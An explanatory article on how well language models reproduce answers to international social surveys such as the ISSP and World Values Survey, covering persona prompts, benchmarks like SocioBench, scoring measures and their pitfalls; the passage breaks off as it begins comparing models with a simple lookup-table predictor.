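# How well language models reproduce answers to international social surveys, and for whom they fail

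## What does it mean to test a language model with an international survey?

International social surveys put the same questions to samples of people in many countries, so that researchers can compare attitudes across borders and over time. Archives publish each person's answers without names but with background details such as age, schooling and religion. Since about 2022, researchers have also used such data to test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They describe a real respondent or a group to the model, give it an item from the survey (a question with its fixed answer options), and compare its answer with the human one.

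### The survey programmes

The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) is an association of research institutes, one per country. Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States founded it in 1984. It now has 45 members and has questioned more than a million people, according to *Welcome to the International Social Survey Programme*, a page by GESIS, the German institute that keeps the archive. Each year the members field one questionnaire on one theme, such as religion or the role of government, and themes are repeated at intervals. Members pay for their own fieldwork, so the number of countries varies with funding. The largest data set, on religion in 2008, covers 42 countries.

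ISSP's *Working Principles* (2022) set the questionnaire at about 60 items, which every country asks in the same order. When a theme is repeated, two-thirds of the items must come from earlier rounds. According to ISSP's guide for prospective members (2022), the questionnaire goes through two years of drafts and comments before members vote on each item, each member having one vote. For translation from the British English source text, ISSP recommends two independent versions and a third person to compare them, and requires at least two people to work together. Each country needs a probability sample of its adults, meaning that the survey team knows every person's chance of selection. The target sample is 1,400 people and the minimum is 1,000. Institutes may not substitute a neighbour for a selected person who is not at home, or fill demographic quotas with whoever is willing to take part.

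The World Values Survey (WVS) covers more countries but has looser sampling rules. It began in 1981 and is run by a non-governmental association, according to *WVS Association (WVSA)*, with a new wave of fieldwork about every five years. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, puts the total at over 450,000 respondents in 120 countries. The WVS and its sister survey, the European Values Study, jointly publish data for 2017 to 2022, which the European Values Study says cover more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries or regions. The WVS guidelines in the IHSN survey catalogue prefer a full probability sample but acknowledge that it may be too expensive, and the World Values Survey says that sampling procedures in its seventh wave differ from country to country. A central team monitored the translations.

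The European Social Survey (ESS) is smaller and more centrally controlled. Its member countries fund a core scientific team that designs the survey and checks its quality, and national teams interview people in their homes. The European Social Survey (2024) lists 22 countries in the first round, in 2002/03, and 39 that have taken part at least once. The survey covers everyone aged 15 or over in a private household, whatever their nationality or language, and requires strict random selection at every stage. Each country must reach an "effective" sample of 1,500, or 800 if it has fewer than two million people. People who live close together tend to resemble each other, so a sample clustered in a few districts holds less information than a spread-out sample of the same size, and a country that uses one must interview more people to reach its target. Translators follow a procedure called TRAPD,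 which stands for translation, review, adjudication, pretest and documentation (AAPOR/WAPOR, *AAPOR WAPOR Task Force Report on Quality in Comparative Surveys*).

This effort doesn't guarantee that "agree" means the same thing in Japanese as in Spanish. The human figures are also estimates. If half of 1,000 randomly chosen people say yes, the true share could easily be three percentage points higher or lower, and that margin doesn't account for the people who refused to take part. A model's estimate that differs from a national survey figure by two points may therefore still match the true share.

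### From a respondent record to a persona prompt

Each row of the published file is a respondent record, which holds one person's answers to the items, a set of background variables and usually a weight, a number that makes the person count for more or less to correct for a sample with, say, too few young men. The ISSP's obligatory background set covers the economic, religious and ethnic background of the respondent and of his or her partner. GESIS's *Background Variables* explains that countries may collect these details in their own way and convert them to the common codes afterwards, so the same level of schooling can come from rather different questions in two countries. Some information may also be missing, because under ISSP's *Ethical Statement* (2026) respondents can refuse any question and national teams anonymise the data before they send it to the archive.

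A persona prompt uses such a record to describe a person or a group and asks the model to answer as, or for, them. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) built prompts from 20 ESS variables, including country, age, marital status, education, household income, political leaning, union membership and internet use. It used a fixed dictionary to translate each code into a sentence, so a 2 in the gender column became "I am female". The study used two framings. In the first-person version, the model takes on the persona and answers directly. In the third-person version, it reads about "a person with the following background" and predicts what that person would say. Other prompts use the second person. The one in *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark based on ISSP data, tells the model that it is a 31-year-old Australian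 woman.

Two neighbours of the same age, income and politics can disagree about nearly anything, and even a survey file with twenty variables records few of the reasons why.

### Silicon sampling

Silicon sampling means using model answers to persona prompts in place of a sample of people. The name comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, who worked with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, and with American data only. They began from a known defect. A model that has learned from internet text has learned from the people who write on the internet, and those people are not a fair sample of any country. Ask such a model how Americans vote and the answer will be skewed. But suppose the model has picked up how the vote depends on a person's background. Then a researcher can take the backgrounds from a proper survey, and only the link between background and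 vote from the model:

P(vote) = Σ P_model(vote | background) × P_survey

The sum runs over all the backgrounds in the survey. The result depends above all on the first factor. Argyle and colleagues coined the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how well a model reproduces the links found in people between background, ideas and attitudes.

Their main test used the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters. For each respondent, they wrote a short first-person backstory from up to ten facts, including race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance. They ended the backstory with an unfinished sentence of the form "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the probability GPT-3 gave each of the two main candidates.

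| Election | Republican vote, GPT-3 | Republican vote, ANES | Same vote, person by person | Same vote, pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

GPT-3's estimate of the overall vote share is very close for 2012 but six points off for 2020, which lies beyond the end of its training text. The person-by-person figures are less impressive than they look because the backstory included party and ideology. GPT-3 matched 97% of votes among strong partisans, but most people could do well at guessing the vote of a self-declared strong Republican. Among pure independents, whose votes can't be guessed from party, the match was not much better than chance. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find these voters hard to predict.

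Another study in the paper went beyond voting, giving GPT-3 a respondent's answers to eleven survey questions and having it supply the twelfth. The associations between answers were similar to those in the human data, with an average difference of 0.026 on Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1. The paper did not check whether individual answers matched in this study, and it states that an exact match at that level was not expected.

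Simulating survey answers is appealing partly because it is inexpensive. One of the paper's studies, in which GPT-3 listed words to describe Democrats and Republicans, cost $29. Wang cites the rising costs and falling response rates of cross-national surveys, and Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, add that simulation might give access to groups that interviewers struggle to reach. In the more modest proposals, a researcher could use a model to try out question wordings or look for relationships worth studying, and then survey real people. A bolder proposal is to replace the respondents altogether. Argyle and colleagues wanted models that researchers could use before human data exist, or where there are none, but in those cases nobody can check the answers. The practical way to find out how far to trust a simulation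 is therefore to run it where a good survey has already been done.

### Whose opinions, and whose simulation?

The other founding study also used American data but had a different aim. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models by OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public and with 60 groups within it, using OpinionQA, a data set of 1,498 questions built from Pew Research Center polls.

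The first experiment gave the models no persona. The researchers posed each question with lettered options and recorded the probability that the model assigned to each letter. They then compared this answer distribution with the human one. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the general public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback, which uses people's ratings to adjust the model, came closest to liberal, educated and well-off Americans. One of them, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, although no sizeable group of people agrees that closely on a contested question.

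In the second experiment, the researchers asked 500 contentious questions and identified one of 22 groups in the prompt. They conveyed the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description, or as an instruction to pretend. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the group's, but the disparities between groups remained. The scoring was generous because, for each question, it counted whichever of the three phrasings came closest to the group's real answers. A researcher without those answers could not make that choice.

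These experiments use similar data and scores but address two separate questions. Wang calls them the cultural-alignment question (which population do a model's answers resemble?) and the survey-simulation question (can the model reproduce the answers of a population that the prompt names?). A model whose unprompted answers resemble those of Californian graduates may or may not be good at reproducing a Bulgarian pensioner's answers, and only a test with the pensioner in the prompt can show which. The scores also need to be interpreted differently. No single set of unprompted answers can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, so a mismatch with at least one group is unavoidable. When the prompt names the group, this limit doesn't apply, because the model can give different answers for each.

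Unprompted answers are also hard to measure reliably. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models and found that the models strongly favoured whichever option was labelled A. When they shuffled the options and averaged the results, the base models (those not further trained to follow instructions) chose each option about equally often, whatever the question. The groups that such a model "represents" best are therefore those whose own answers are most evenly spread. Later work, notably the GlobalOpinionQA benchmark, extended the cultural-alignment question to many countries. Benchmarks that turn respondent records into persona prompts address the survey-simulation question.

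### Three levels of being right

A simulation can reproduce one person's answers, a group's overall results, or the differences between groups. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the others. Suppose a survey asks whether shops should open on Sundays, and 60% of people in country A say yes, compared with 30% in country B. Marta lives in country A and says no.

At the individual level, the model reads Marta's background and has to pick "no", the answer she gave. Individual accuracy is the share of cases in which the model picks the same option as the real respondent. A model that ignores people's backgrounds and answers "yes" for everyone in country A gets Marta wrong but still scores 60%, because 60% of respondents there said "yes".

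A group-level test checks whether the model's answers for country A split 60 to 40, not whether it matches Marta's answer. The usual measures compare two answer distributions. One of the most common is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS divergence), which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. It is calculated by averaging the two distributions, measuring how far each lies from that average, and taking the mean of the two distances. Each distance is the sum, over all options, of the option's share in that distribution multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of that share to the option's average share.

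Suppose the model's answers for country A split 90 to 10. The midpoint between 60/40 and 90/10 is 75/25.

- People: 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.75) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) = −0.193 + 0.271 = 0.078
- Model: 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = 0.237 − 0.132 = 0.105
- JS divergence: (0.078 + 0.105) / 2 ≈ 0.09

An error of 30 percentage points, which is very large for a poll, can give a Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence of only 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a small value can still reflect a large error. Some software also returns the square root, the JS distance, which would be 0.30 here.

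The measure also does not account for the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers "a great deal", a model that always says "a fair amount" gets a JS divergence of 1, and so does a model that always says "not at all". For this reason, Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the scale the answers would have to move to match. The problem does not arise for yes-or-no items.

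A model can match more individuals than another model and still reproduce the group's distribution less accurately. The model that says "yes" for everybody in country A matches 60% of individuals, but its answers have a JS divergence of 0.24 from the real population's. A model that ignores Marta's background and answers at random, "yes" six times in ten, has a JS divergence of 0 but matches only 52% of individuals on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

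A model can also be tested on the difference between countries, which is often what comparative researchers want to know. In the survey, 60% of people in A and 30% in B favour Sunday shopping. A model that gives 50% for A and 40% for B is only ten points out in each country, and both JS divergences are below 0.01, about as good as such scores get. But it shrinks the gap between the countries from 30 points to 10. A model that gives 80% and 50% is further off in both countries but gets the gap exactly right.

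## How is a benchmark built from survey records?

To build a benchmark from a survey archive, researchers must convert its tables of codes into sentences for a language model, and their choices in doing so affect the final score. SocioBench is a useful example because Wang and colleagues published their conversion instructions, sample records and full prompt along with the results.

### From the ISSP archive to 277,500 comparisons

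The benchmark draws on ten ISSP questionnaires from 2012 to 2021, one per theme or "domain", with 481,629 respondent records between them.

| Domain | Year | Countries | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family and changing gender roles | 2012 | 39 | 54 |
| National identity | 2013 | 35 | 60 |
| Citizenship | 2014 | 33 | 59 |
| Work orientations | 2015 | 35 | 57 |
| Role of government | 2016 | 30 | 60 |
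| Social networks | 2017 | 28 | 59 |
| Religion | 2018 | 30 | 59 |
| Social inequality | 2019 | 25 | 46 |
| Environment | 2020 | 28 | 50 |
| Health and health care | 2021 | 28 | 51 |

The first step was to recover the survey questions. Each data set has a PDF that lists every variable with its question text and answer codes. Wang and colleagues gave these PDFs to a language model and told it to return each variable's code, a short label, the full question, the answer options, and any options that apply only in certain countries. They also told it to skip notes meant for interviewers and keep the original English wording. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) state in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, a form that accompanies the paper, that human experts verified the conversion. At least one error seems to have survived, if only in an illustration. A published example shows an item about voting with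 a scale from 1 to 3, but the survey used 1 to 7.

Next, Wang and colleagues dropped open-ended questions and invalid responses such as "Not applicable", which left 555 items with fixed options. Of these, 321 offer five options and 128 offer four, so blind guessing would match the real answer a little more than one time in five. The filter also affects people who have no view. The ISSP's codes for ratings of this kind include "can't choose", but the published prompt only lets the model pick a number from 1 to 7. The test therefore can't show whether a model would correctly predict how many people can't answer a question, which a survey researcher may well want to know.

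Some countries worded the answer options differently. One citizenship item asks whether most people are better informed about politics than the respondent is, with options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". In Japan the scale ran from "I think so" to "I don't think so". SocioBench stores these variants alongside the standard options and uses them for respondents from that country. Otherwise the model would have to predict whether a Japanese respondent "strongly" agrees, which the interviewer didn't ask.

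Running every item for every respondent would have taken more than 20 million prompts, so Wang and colleagues drew a sample of about 1%. They chose 500 people per domain, or 5,000 in all, by sampling at random within each country. Pairing each person with every item in their domain gives 277,500 comparisons.

In the citizenship domain, each of the 33 countries contributes 15 or 16 people, so Iceland counts as much as India, and the average accuracy weights countries equally rather than by population. That is reasonable for a cross-national benchmark, but 15 people are too few to measure one country's opinions reliably. If half of them say yes, the true share could easily be 25 percentage points higher or lower. South Africa is the only African country in this domain, so a result for "Africa" rests on 15 South Africans.

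The overall average is much steadier. When Wang and colleagues doubled and then quadrupled the sample for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, its average accuracy changed by about 0.1 percentage points. Accuracy in individual domains changed more; on the family items, it rose by 1.3 points.

A benchmark can also save on model calls while keeping a large human sample for comparison. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested models on ten items from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey, and 16 from the World Values Survey (WVS). They ran the models on only about 100 respondents per item but calculated the human answer distributions from the full data files, which hold 14,704 usable respondents for the GSS and 91,774 for the WVS.

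### The prompt and the score

The SocioBench prompt opens with an instruction to take on the identity of a real ISSP participant and answer truthfully from the personal information alone. It then lists 44 to 47 attributes, depending on the domain, worded as in the survey's codebook. The published example describes a 31-year-old Australian woman who completed Year 10, works 40 hours a week for a private company and supervises 12 people. Her husband works 48 hours a week in advertising or marketing. She has no religion, has never belonged to a union, lives on the edge of a big city in South Australia and voted Labor.

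Parts of the list would puzzle a human reader. It gives the woman's personal income as 5200, with no currency or period, and ends with her identification number in the data file. In another published record, the weekly working hours of a retired Lithuanian woman appear as "NAP (code 2 or 3 in WORK)", archive shorthand for a question that did not apply to her. A strong model can probably work this out, but it may cause a small model to make errors unrelated to its knowledge of Lithuania.

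The item and its options, in shuffled order, follow the profile. In the example, the seven points of a scale appear as 4, 5, 7, 1, 2, 6, 3. The model has to write a justification of six to ten sentences and then give the number of one option. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family scored 0.4 and 0.7 points higher when Wang and colleagues removed the justification requirement.

The benchmark measures individual accuracy, which gives credit only when the model's answer exactly matches the respondent's. In the example that introduces the benchmark, a 50-year-old Australian woman was asked how important it is for a good citizen always to vote in elections, from 1 (not at all important) to 7 (very important). The model predicts 7, with the explanation that she holds strong beliefs about civic responsibility. She actually answered 4, so the prediction gets no credit. A prediction of 5 would also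 have got none, although it is much closer.

Exact matching does not require deciding how far "agree" lies from "strongly agree". However, items with more options are harder to match, so part of any difference in accuracy between two domains may come from the length of their scales.

Wang and colleagues mark SocioBench as multilingual when they compare it with other data sets, but every survey item and role-play prompt they print is in English. The conversion instructions also ask for the English text, and the paper reports no results in any other language. Even the Japanese answer options are translated into English. The model therefore gets an English version of a question that a respondent in Osaka answered in Japanese, along with a list of facts about her in English. If a model does badly on Japan, the translation could be part of the reason.

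### WorldValuesBench and LLM-S³

*WorldValuesBench*, by Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, applies the same idea to the World Values Survey (WVS). The model receives a person's demographic details and a question about values, and must answer with a rating. The 16 items in Chen and colleagues' WVS test come from this benchmark's probe set, a smaller selection of questions for testing models. Eleven of the 16 use a scale from 1 to 10. One asks how important God is in the respondent's life, and another asks how justifiable it is to avoid paying a fare on public transport.

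On a long answer scale, exact matching is a strict test, since many people could not explain why they chose 7 rather than 8. WorldValuesBench instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which penalises a model less for predicting 8 than for predicting 1 when people answer 7.

Distance measured person by person, as the average gap between each predicted answer and the true one, can favor a model that gives everyone the same answer. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly over a ten-point scale. A model that predicts 5 for everyone is off by 2.5 points on average, while a model that reproduces the spread perfectly but assigns the answers to people at random is off by 3.3. The first model scores better even though it has learned only where the middle of the scale is.

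LLM-S³ covers more kinds of survey but fewer parts of the world. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents*, assembled it from 11 public data sets on public affairs, work and income, household behaviour, and health. In the first of its two tasks, the model fills in attributes missing from a respondent's record. This imitates the situation of a government office that knows its residents' ages and incomes but not their views on public transport. In the second, the model generates a whole set of respondents, with or without context about the population.

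For the first task, Zhao, Yuan and their co-authors scored multiple-choice items by individual accuracy and numerical items by how closely the overall distribution of the model's answers matched the survey's. A model could therefore score well on the numerical items without predicting any one person's answer correctly, and the two sets of scores can't be added together or compared. When the models were shown five worked examples before the question, average accuracy on the multiple-choice items rose from 44.5% to 45.3%, while the score on the numerical items fell slightly. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, all from 2024 or earlier. The data come mostly from North America and Europe, so LLM-S³ provides little evidence about how accuracy varies across the world.

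### Four ways to get an answer out of a model

A survey respondent gives one answer to a question, while a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers can turn those probabilities into survey data in several ways.

The simplest is to ask for one answer per respondent, as in SocioBench. What comes back then depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how often the model picks anything other than its most likely option. If the model gives option *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* it chooses that option with probability

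*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Wang and colleagues used 0.5, which squares them before rescaling. In the Sunday-shopping example, suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 60%, exactly the share of people in country A who say yes. If it answers without first writing out reasons, it will say yes in 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 69% of cases. The lower temperature raises its expected individual accuracy from 52% to 54%, but puts its answer distribution nine points off the country's.

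A second method is to give the model the same prompt many times and count the answers. This recovers a distribution only if the answers vary. Chen and colleagues ran each prompt twice at the model's default temperature, normally 1. On the GSS items, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in only 1.1% of cases, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2.6%. With so little variation, a hundred runs of a prompt would usually produce the same answer nearly every time, even though a hundred people with the same background would disagree.

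The third method is to read the model's probabilities directly. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) label the options A, B, C and so on, and request the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens of the reply. They keep the tokens that match an option and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. If A has 50%, B has 20% and other tokens have 30%, the estimate is 71% for A and 29% for B. When a valid letter is missing from the top 20, they estimate its share from the probability left over.

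Reading a model's answer from its first-token probabilities takes only one request per item and group, which mattered in a study of 2,420 demographic groups in 59 countries. Jian and colleagues also checked the method against written answers and found high agreement in their setting. The method works only if the developer gives access to the probabilities, and it suits models that answer immediately, because the first token isn't an answer when a model starts by writing out its reasoning.

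Jian and colleagues define "accuracy" as 1 minus the JS divergence between the model's answer distribution and the human one, rather than as exact matching. On this scale, the model in the earlier example that was 30 percentage points off would have an accuracy of 0.91. Because the two measures differ, an accuracy of 0.91 here and a SocioBench score of 38% do not show that one model is far better than the other.

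Finally, a researcher can ask the model for a distribution. Chen and colleagues used two prompt formats: one asked the model to predict a single answer for a respondent with a given profile, and the other asked for the probability that the respondent would choose each option. The same model can score very differently in the two formats. On the WVS items, Sonnet 4.6 had a JS divergence of 0.274 with single answers and 0.037 with probabilities. Its individual accuracy rose much less, from 24% to 28%, when the most probable option was counted as its guess. Much of the model's apparent failure to reproduce public opinion in the single-answer format is therefore a failure to express uncertainty, which it can state as probabilities when asked.

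### Small changes to the prompt

Trivial changes to a prompt can change a model's answers, which makes its score harder to trust. Chen and colleagues tested two such changes on the Claude models. When they reversed the order of the options on the GSS items, Sonnet 4.6 changed 9.8% of its answers and Haiku 4.5 changed 10.8%. On the WVS items, which have longer scales, a spot check found 14.3% for Sonnet and 22.6% for Haiku. When they rewrote the bulleted profile as a sentence beginning "a person with", about 9% of the GSS answers changed. These rates are roughly four to ten times as high as when the same models get an identical prompt twice.

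The overall score usually changes less than the individual answers do, because some changes turn a wrong answer into a right one and others do the opposite. Reversing the options changed more than a tenth of Haiku's answers on the GSS but raised its accuracy by only 1.9 points, from 58.7% to 60.6%. A new prompt probably won't change the ranking of models that are several points apart, but it may change the ranking of models one point apart. Claims about what a particular respondent would say are even less reliable.

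Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner found an early sign of the same problem in 2023, when the models they tested preferred option A. Those models were given no persona and many were small, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. But the problem evidently persisted in the models of 2025 and 2026.

SocioBench shuffles the answer options so that a model's preference for a certain position adds random noise instead of favouring the same answer every time. Shuffling makes rating scales slightly odder, since people normally see the numbers 1 to 7 in sequence and a model might see 4, 5, 7, 1, 2, 6, 3. Another remedy is to ask every question in both forward and reverse order and average the results, but this requires more queries. Researchers who compare two models should at least give both the same orders.

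### Replies that can't be scored

Software has to extract an answer from each of the model's replies, and a carelessly written program may read "10" as "1" on a ten-point scale. When Chen and colleagues ask for a single answer, they accept the first valid letter or number in the reply. When they ask for a distribution, they look for a block of structured text that gives a probability for each option. If the program finds no usable answer, they mark the reply as invalid.

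The larger models seldom give invalid replies when asked for a single answer, but invalid replies are more common when models are asked for a distribution. Llama-3.1-8B gave an invalid reply in 57% of cases on the GSS and 85% on the WVS, where only 440 usable replies remained. Haiku 4.5 gave an invalid reply in 40% of cases on the WVS, while Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Llama-3.3-70B gave none. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to long numeric scales and smaller models. They also limited each reply to 100 tokens, which may have caused some of the failures on the WVS because it leaves little room for ten labelled probabilities.

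How invalid replies are handled can matter more than any other design choice. When they are left out, Llama-3.1-8B has an accuracy of 51% on the GSS and 18% on the WVS with the distribution prompt. Counting them as wrong lowers these figures to 22% and 3%, and lowers Haiku's accuracy on the WVS from 27% to 16%. The right treatment depends on the use. Researchers who want to know what a model has learned about people may prefer to leave invalid replies out, though the remaining cases could be the easy ones. Anyone who needs an answer for every simulated respondent has to count them as failures. Wang and colleagues divide by the number of valid cases and don't report the rate of invalid replies, so SocioBench scores don't show how often a model failed to produce a usable answer.

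Badly structured output becomes a bigger problem when the model has to produce more than one answer. In LLM-S³, Zhao and colleagues call it a major bottleneck, especially when the model has to generate a complete set of respondents.

### When the profile gives the answer away

The Australian profile in the SocioBench prompt includes the line "Did respondent vote in last general election: Yes", and the next item is about how important it is always to vote. A model can make a decent prediction from that line alone, without having learned anything about Australians or 31-year-old women.

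Models do use such hints. Wang and colleagues print Qwen3-32B's reasoning for the retired Lithuanian woman on the same item. The reasoning covers her age, religion and schooling, but keeps returning to her vote in the last election. The model infers from this that voting must be important to her and settles on the highest rating. The hint can also mislead. In Australia, where voting is compulsory, a person may vote because the law requires it without thinking that voting matters much.

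Besides voting, the SocioBench profile gives a person's denomination and how often they attend religious services. These details are ordinary background for an item about pollution, but they come close to giving the answer to an item about belief in God, because hardly anyone who goes to church every week is an atheist. The profile can also include where people place themselves on a ladder from the bottom to the top of society, which is more an opinion about inequality than a demographic fact.

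The same difficulty arises with shorter profiles. Chen and colleagues include political views and party in their GSS profiles, and the GSS items ask about abortion, gun permits and the death penalty. Their WVS profiles contain only age group, sex, education, country and whether the person lives in a town or the countryside. A model therefore has more information about an American in the GSS than about one in the WVS, which may explain part of any difference between the two surveys.

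Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is supposed to show. The government office described in LLM-S³ would have reason to use any variable that predicts the missing answer. A benchmark may instead be presented as a test of whether a model understands how people's circumstances shape their attitudes. In that case, if the profile already contains an attitude, or behaviour that follows directly from one, a high score may only show that the model can recognise two versions of the same question.

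One solution is to remove such variables, as Wang's 2026 study of the European Social Survey did with seven of them. But a variable that reveals the answer to one item may be a legitimate clue to another, as church attendance is to views on divorce. Removing variables item by item would be more precise, but with 555 items and more than 40 attributes, it would take over 20,000 decisions, many of them debatable. An easier check is to give the same profile to a simple statistical predictor. If the predictor does as well as the language model, the information was in the profile and the language model added nothing.

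## How often do models give the answer a real person gave?

On SocioBench, the best models match the real respondent's answer a little less than four times in ten. Wang and colleagues tested 14 models from 2024 and early 2025. Average individual accuracy ranged from 33.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, to 38.5% for both GPT-4o, from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a version of Meta's Llama that the Chinese company DeepSeek retrained to reason in writing before it answers. Blind guessing would score 22.1%.

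Wang and colleagues describe these as results in "complex survey scenarios". The complexity lies in the long profiles and the range of topics and countries. The setup is otherwise simple, as there is no interviewer and the model doesn't see how the person answered the other items.

### SocioBench by topic and by model

GPT-4o did best on citizenship and worst on health. Part of that difference arises because the number of answer options varies between topics. Subtracting the score expected from blind guessing changes the ranking of topics somewhat.

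| Domain | GPT-4o | Blind guessing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 40.76% | 20.84% | 19.92 |
| Citizenship | 44.30% | 25.93% | 18.37 |
| Social networks | 36.69% | 18.65% | 18.04 |
| Family and changing gender roles | 39.14% | 21.58% | 17.56 |
| Social inequality | 36.62% | 20.25% | 16.37 |
| Role of government | 39.86% | 23.64% | 16.22 |
| Work orientations | 38.94% | 22.99% | 15.95 |
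| Health and health care | 35.33% | 21.24% | 14.09 |
| Environment | 37.07% | 23.22% | 13.85 |
| National identity | 36.35% | 23.02% | 13.33 |

Religion now comes first, perhaps because the religious details in the profile reveal some of the answers. Social networks moves up from seventh place to third. Wang and colleagues think the domains differ probably because the training text covers some subjects better than others, but they didn't test this. Another explanation may be that people agree more on some subjects, which makes their answers easier to match.

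Bigger models are only slightly more accurate. In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy rose from 33.4% with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 36.0% with 32 billion and 37.2% with 72 billion. The newer Qwen3-32B scored 35.7%, slightly less than the Qwen2.5 model of the same size.

Reasoning helps even less, because a model can use it to combine the facts in a profile but not to supply missing ones. Qwen3 models have a "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning before they answer. It added an average of 0.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.9 for the 32-billion one, gains about as small as the loss from having to justify each answer. The smaller model gained 2.7 points on family items but lost 2.1 on citizenship. DeepSeek's retrained version of Llama-3.3-70B scored 38.5%, compared with 38.4% for the original.

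The training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant may also limit how well newer models reproduce people's answers. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, Binz and colleagues found that the raw Qwen models got better at predicting human behaviour with each generation, while the assistant versions fell further behind. They tested behaviour in many kinds of task, so the finding may not fully apply to surveys.

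Results from the WVS are similar. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and a large Qwen3 model on 16 questions about gender, politics and religion, using the profiles of 100 respondents. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 42% across all models, topics and prompts. Telling the models to reason step by step made little difference for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3, but Llama 4 gained nine points on gender and lost three on politics.

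Many of the wrong answers were close to the right one. On the political questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the person's exact answer in 41% of cases. When Yu and colleagues merged answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree", it chose the right side in about 73%. That is better than chance, but hardly accurate enough to replace a particular person's answers.

### What a score of 38% could mean

Suppose an item has four options, chosen by 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of people, and the profiles don't help predict who chooses which. Three very different simulations would score as follows.

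| How the simulation answers | Expected individual accuracy | Its answer distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the most common option | 50% | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Draws at random from the true distribution | 36.5% | 50 / 30 / 15 / 5 |
| Guesses blindly | 25% | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 |

The middle figure is the chance that two people drawn at random give the same answer: 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365. As in the Sunday-shopping example, a simulation that reproduces public opinion perfectly scores lower than one in which everyone gives the most common answer, here by 13.5 points. For any item, if *p*ᵢ is the share of people who choose option *i*, a random draw from the true distribution scores Σ *p*ᵢ², which is never higher than the largest share. A simulation can therefore score higher on exact-match accuracy by giving less varied answers than people do.

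On this item, a model that scored 38% would do better than one that drew answers at random in the population's exact proportions, but much worse than a rule that gives everyone the most common answer, whatever their background. Wang and colleagues compare their models only with blind guessing. They don't report how often the most common answer would have been right, so readers can't tell from their scores whether GPT-4o beats that rule.

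Accuracy and variety also conflict in real tests. On Yu and colleagues' political questions with a plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini was more accurate than Qwen3 (41% against 37%), but its answer distributions were further from the human ones (a Wasserstein distance of 0.63 against 0.36). When Wang and colleagues compared answer distributions on a handful of family and health items, Llama-3.3-70B concentrated its answers the most and Qwen3-32B spread them more evenly. Llama was about three to four points more accurate than Qwen in both domains. The two models differ in other ways too, so the concentration may not explain the whole lead.

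Models released in 2026 also vary their answers too little when they predict individuals. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, had six of them predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 WVS respondents in 66 countries. Among real people at the same income level, the standard deviation (how widely answers spread) averaged 2.17 points. It was 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 5, 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and close to 1 for the other three. Powdthavee did not set out to measure exact matches.

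Even the best guesses vary less than the real answers, because nobody can predict the part of a person's satisfaction that is unrelated to the profile. A narrow spread is therefore not necessarily an error. If the profile accounted for a sixth of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), ideal guesses would have 41% of the real standard deviation. Claude Sonnet 5's guesses had about that spread, though this doesn't prove they were good. A model can't be both the best predictor of each individual and a realistic sample of the population unless the profile fully determines the answer.

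### Language models against a lookup table

A fairer test of individual accuracy compares the model with a simple predictor given the same profile. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues ran this test on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, using their American GSS items and their WVS items from 63 countries.

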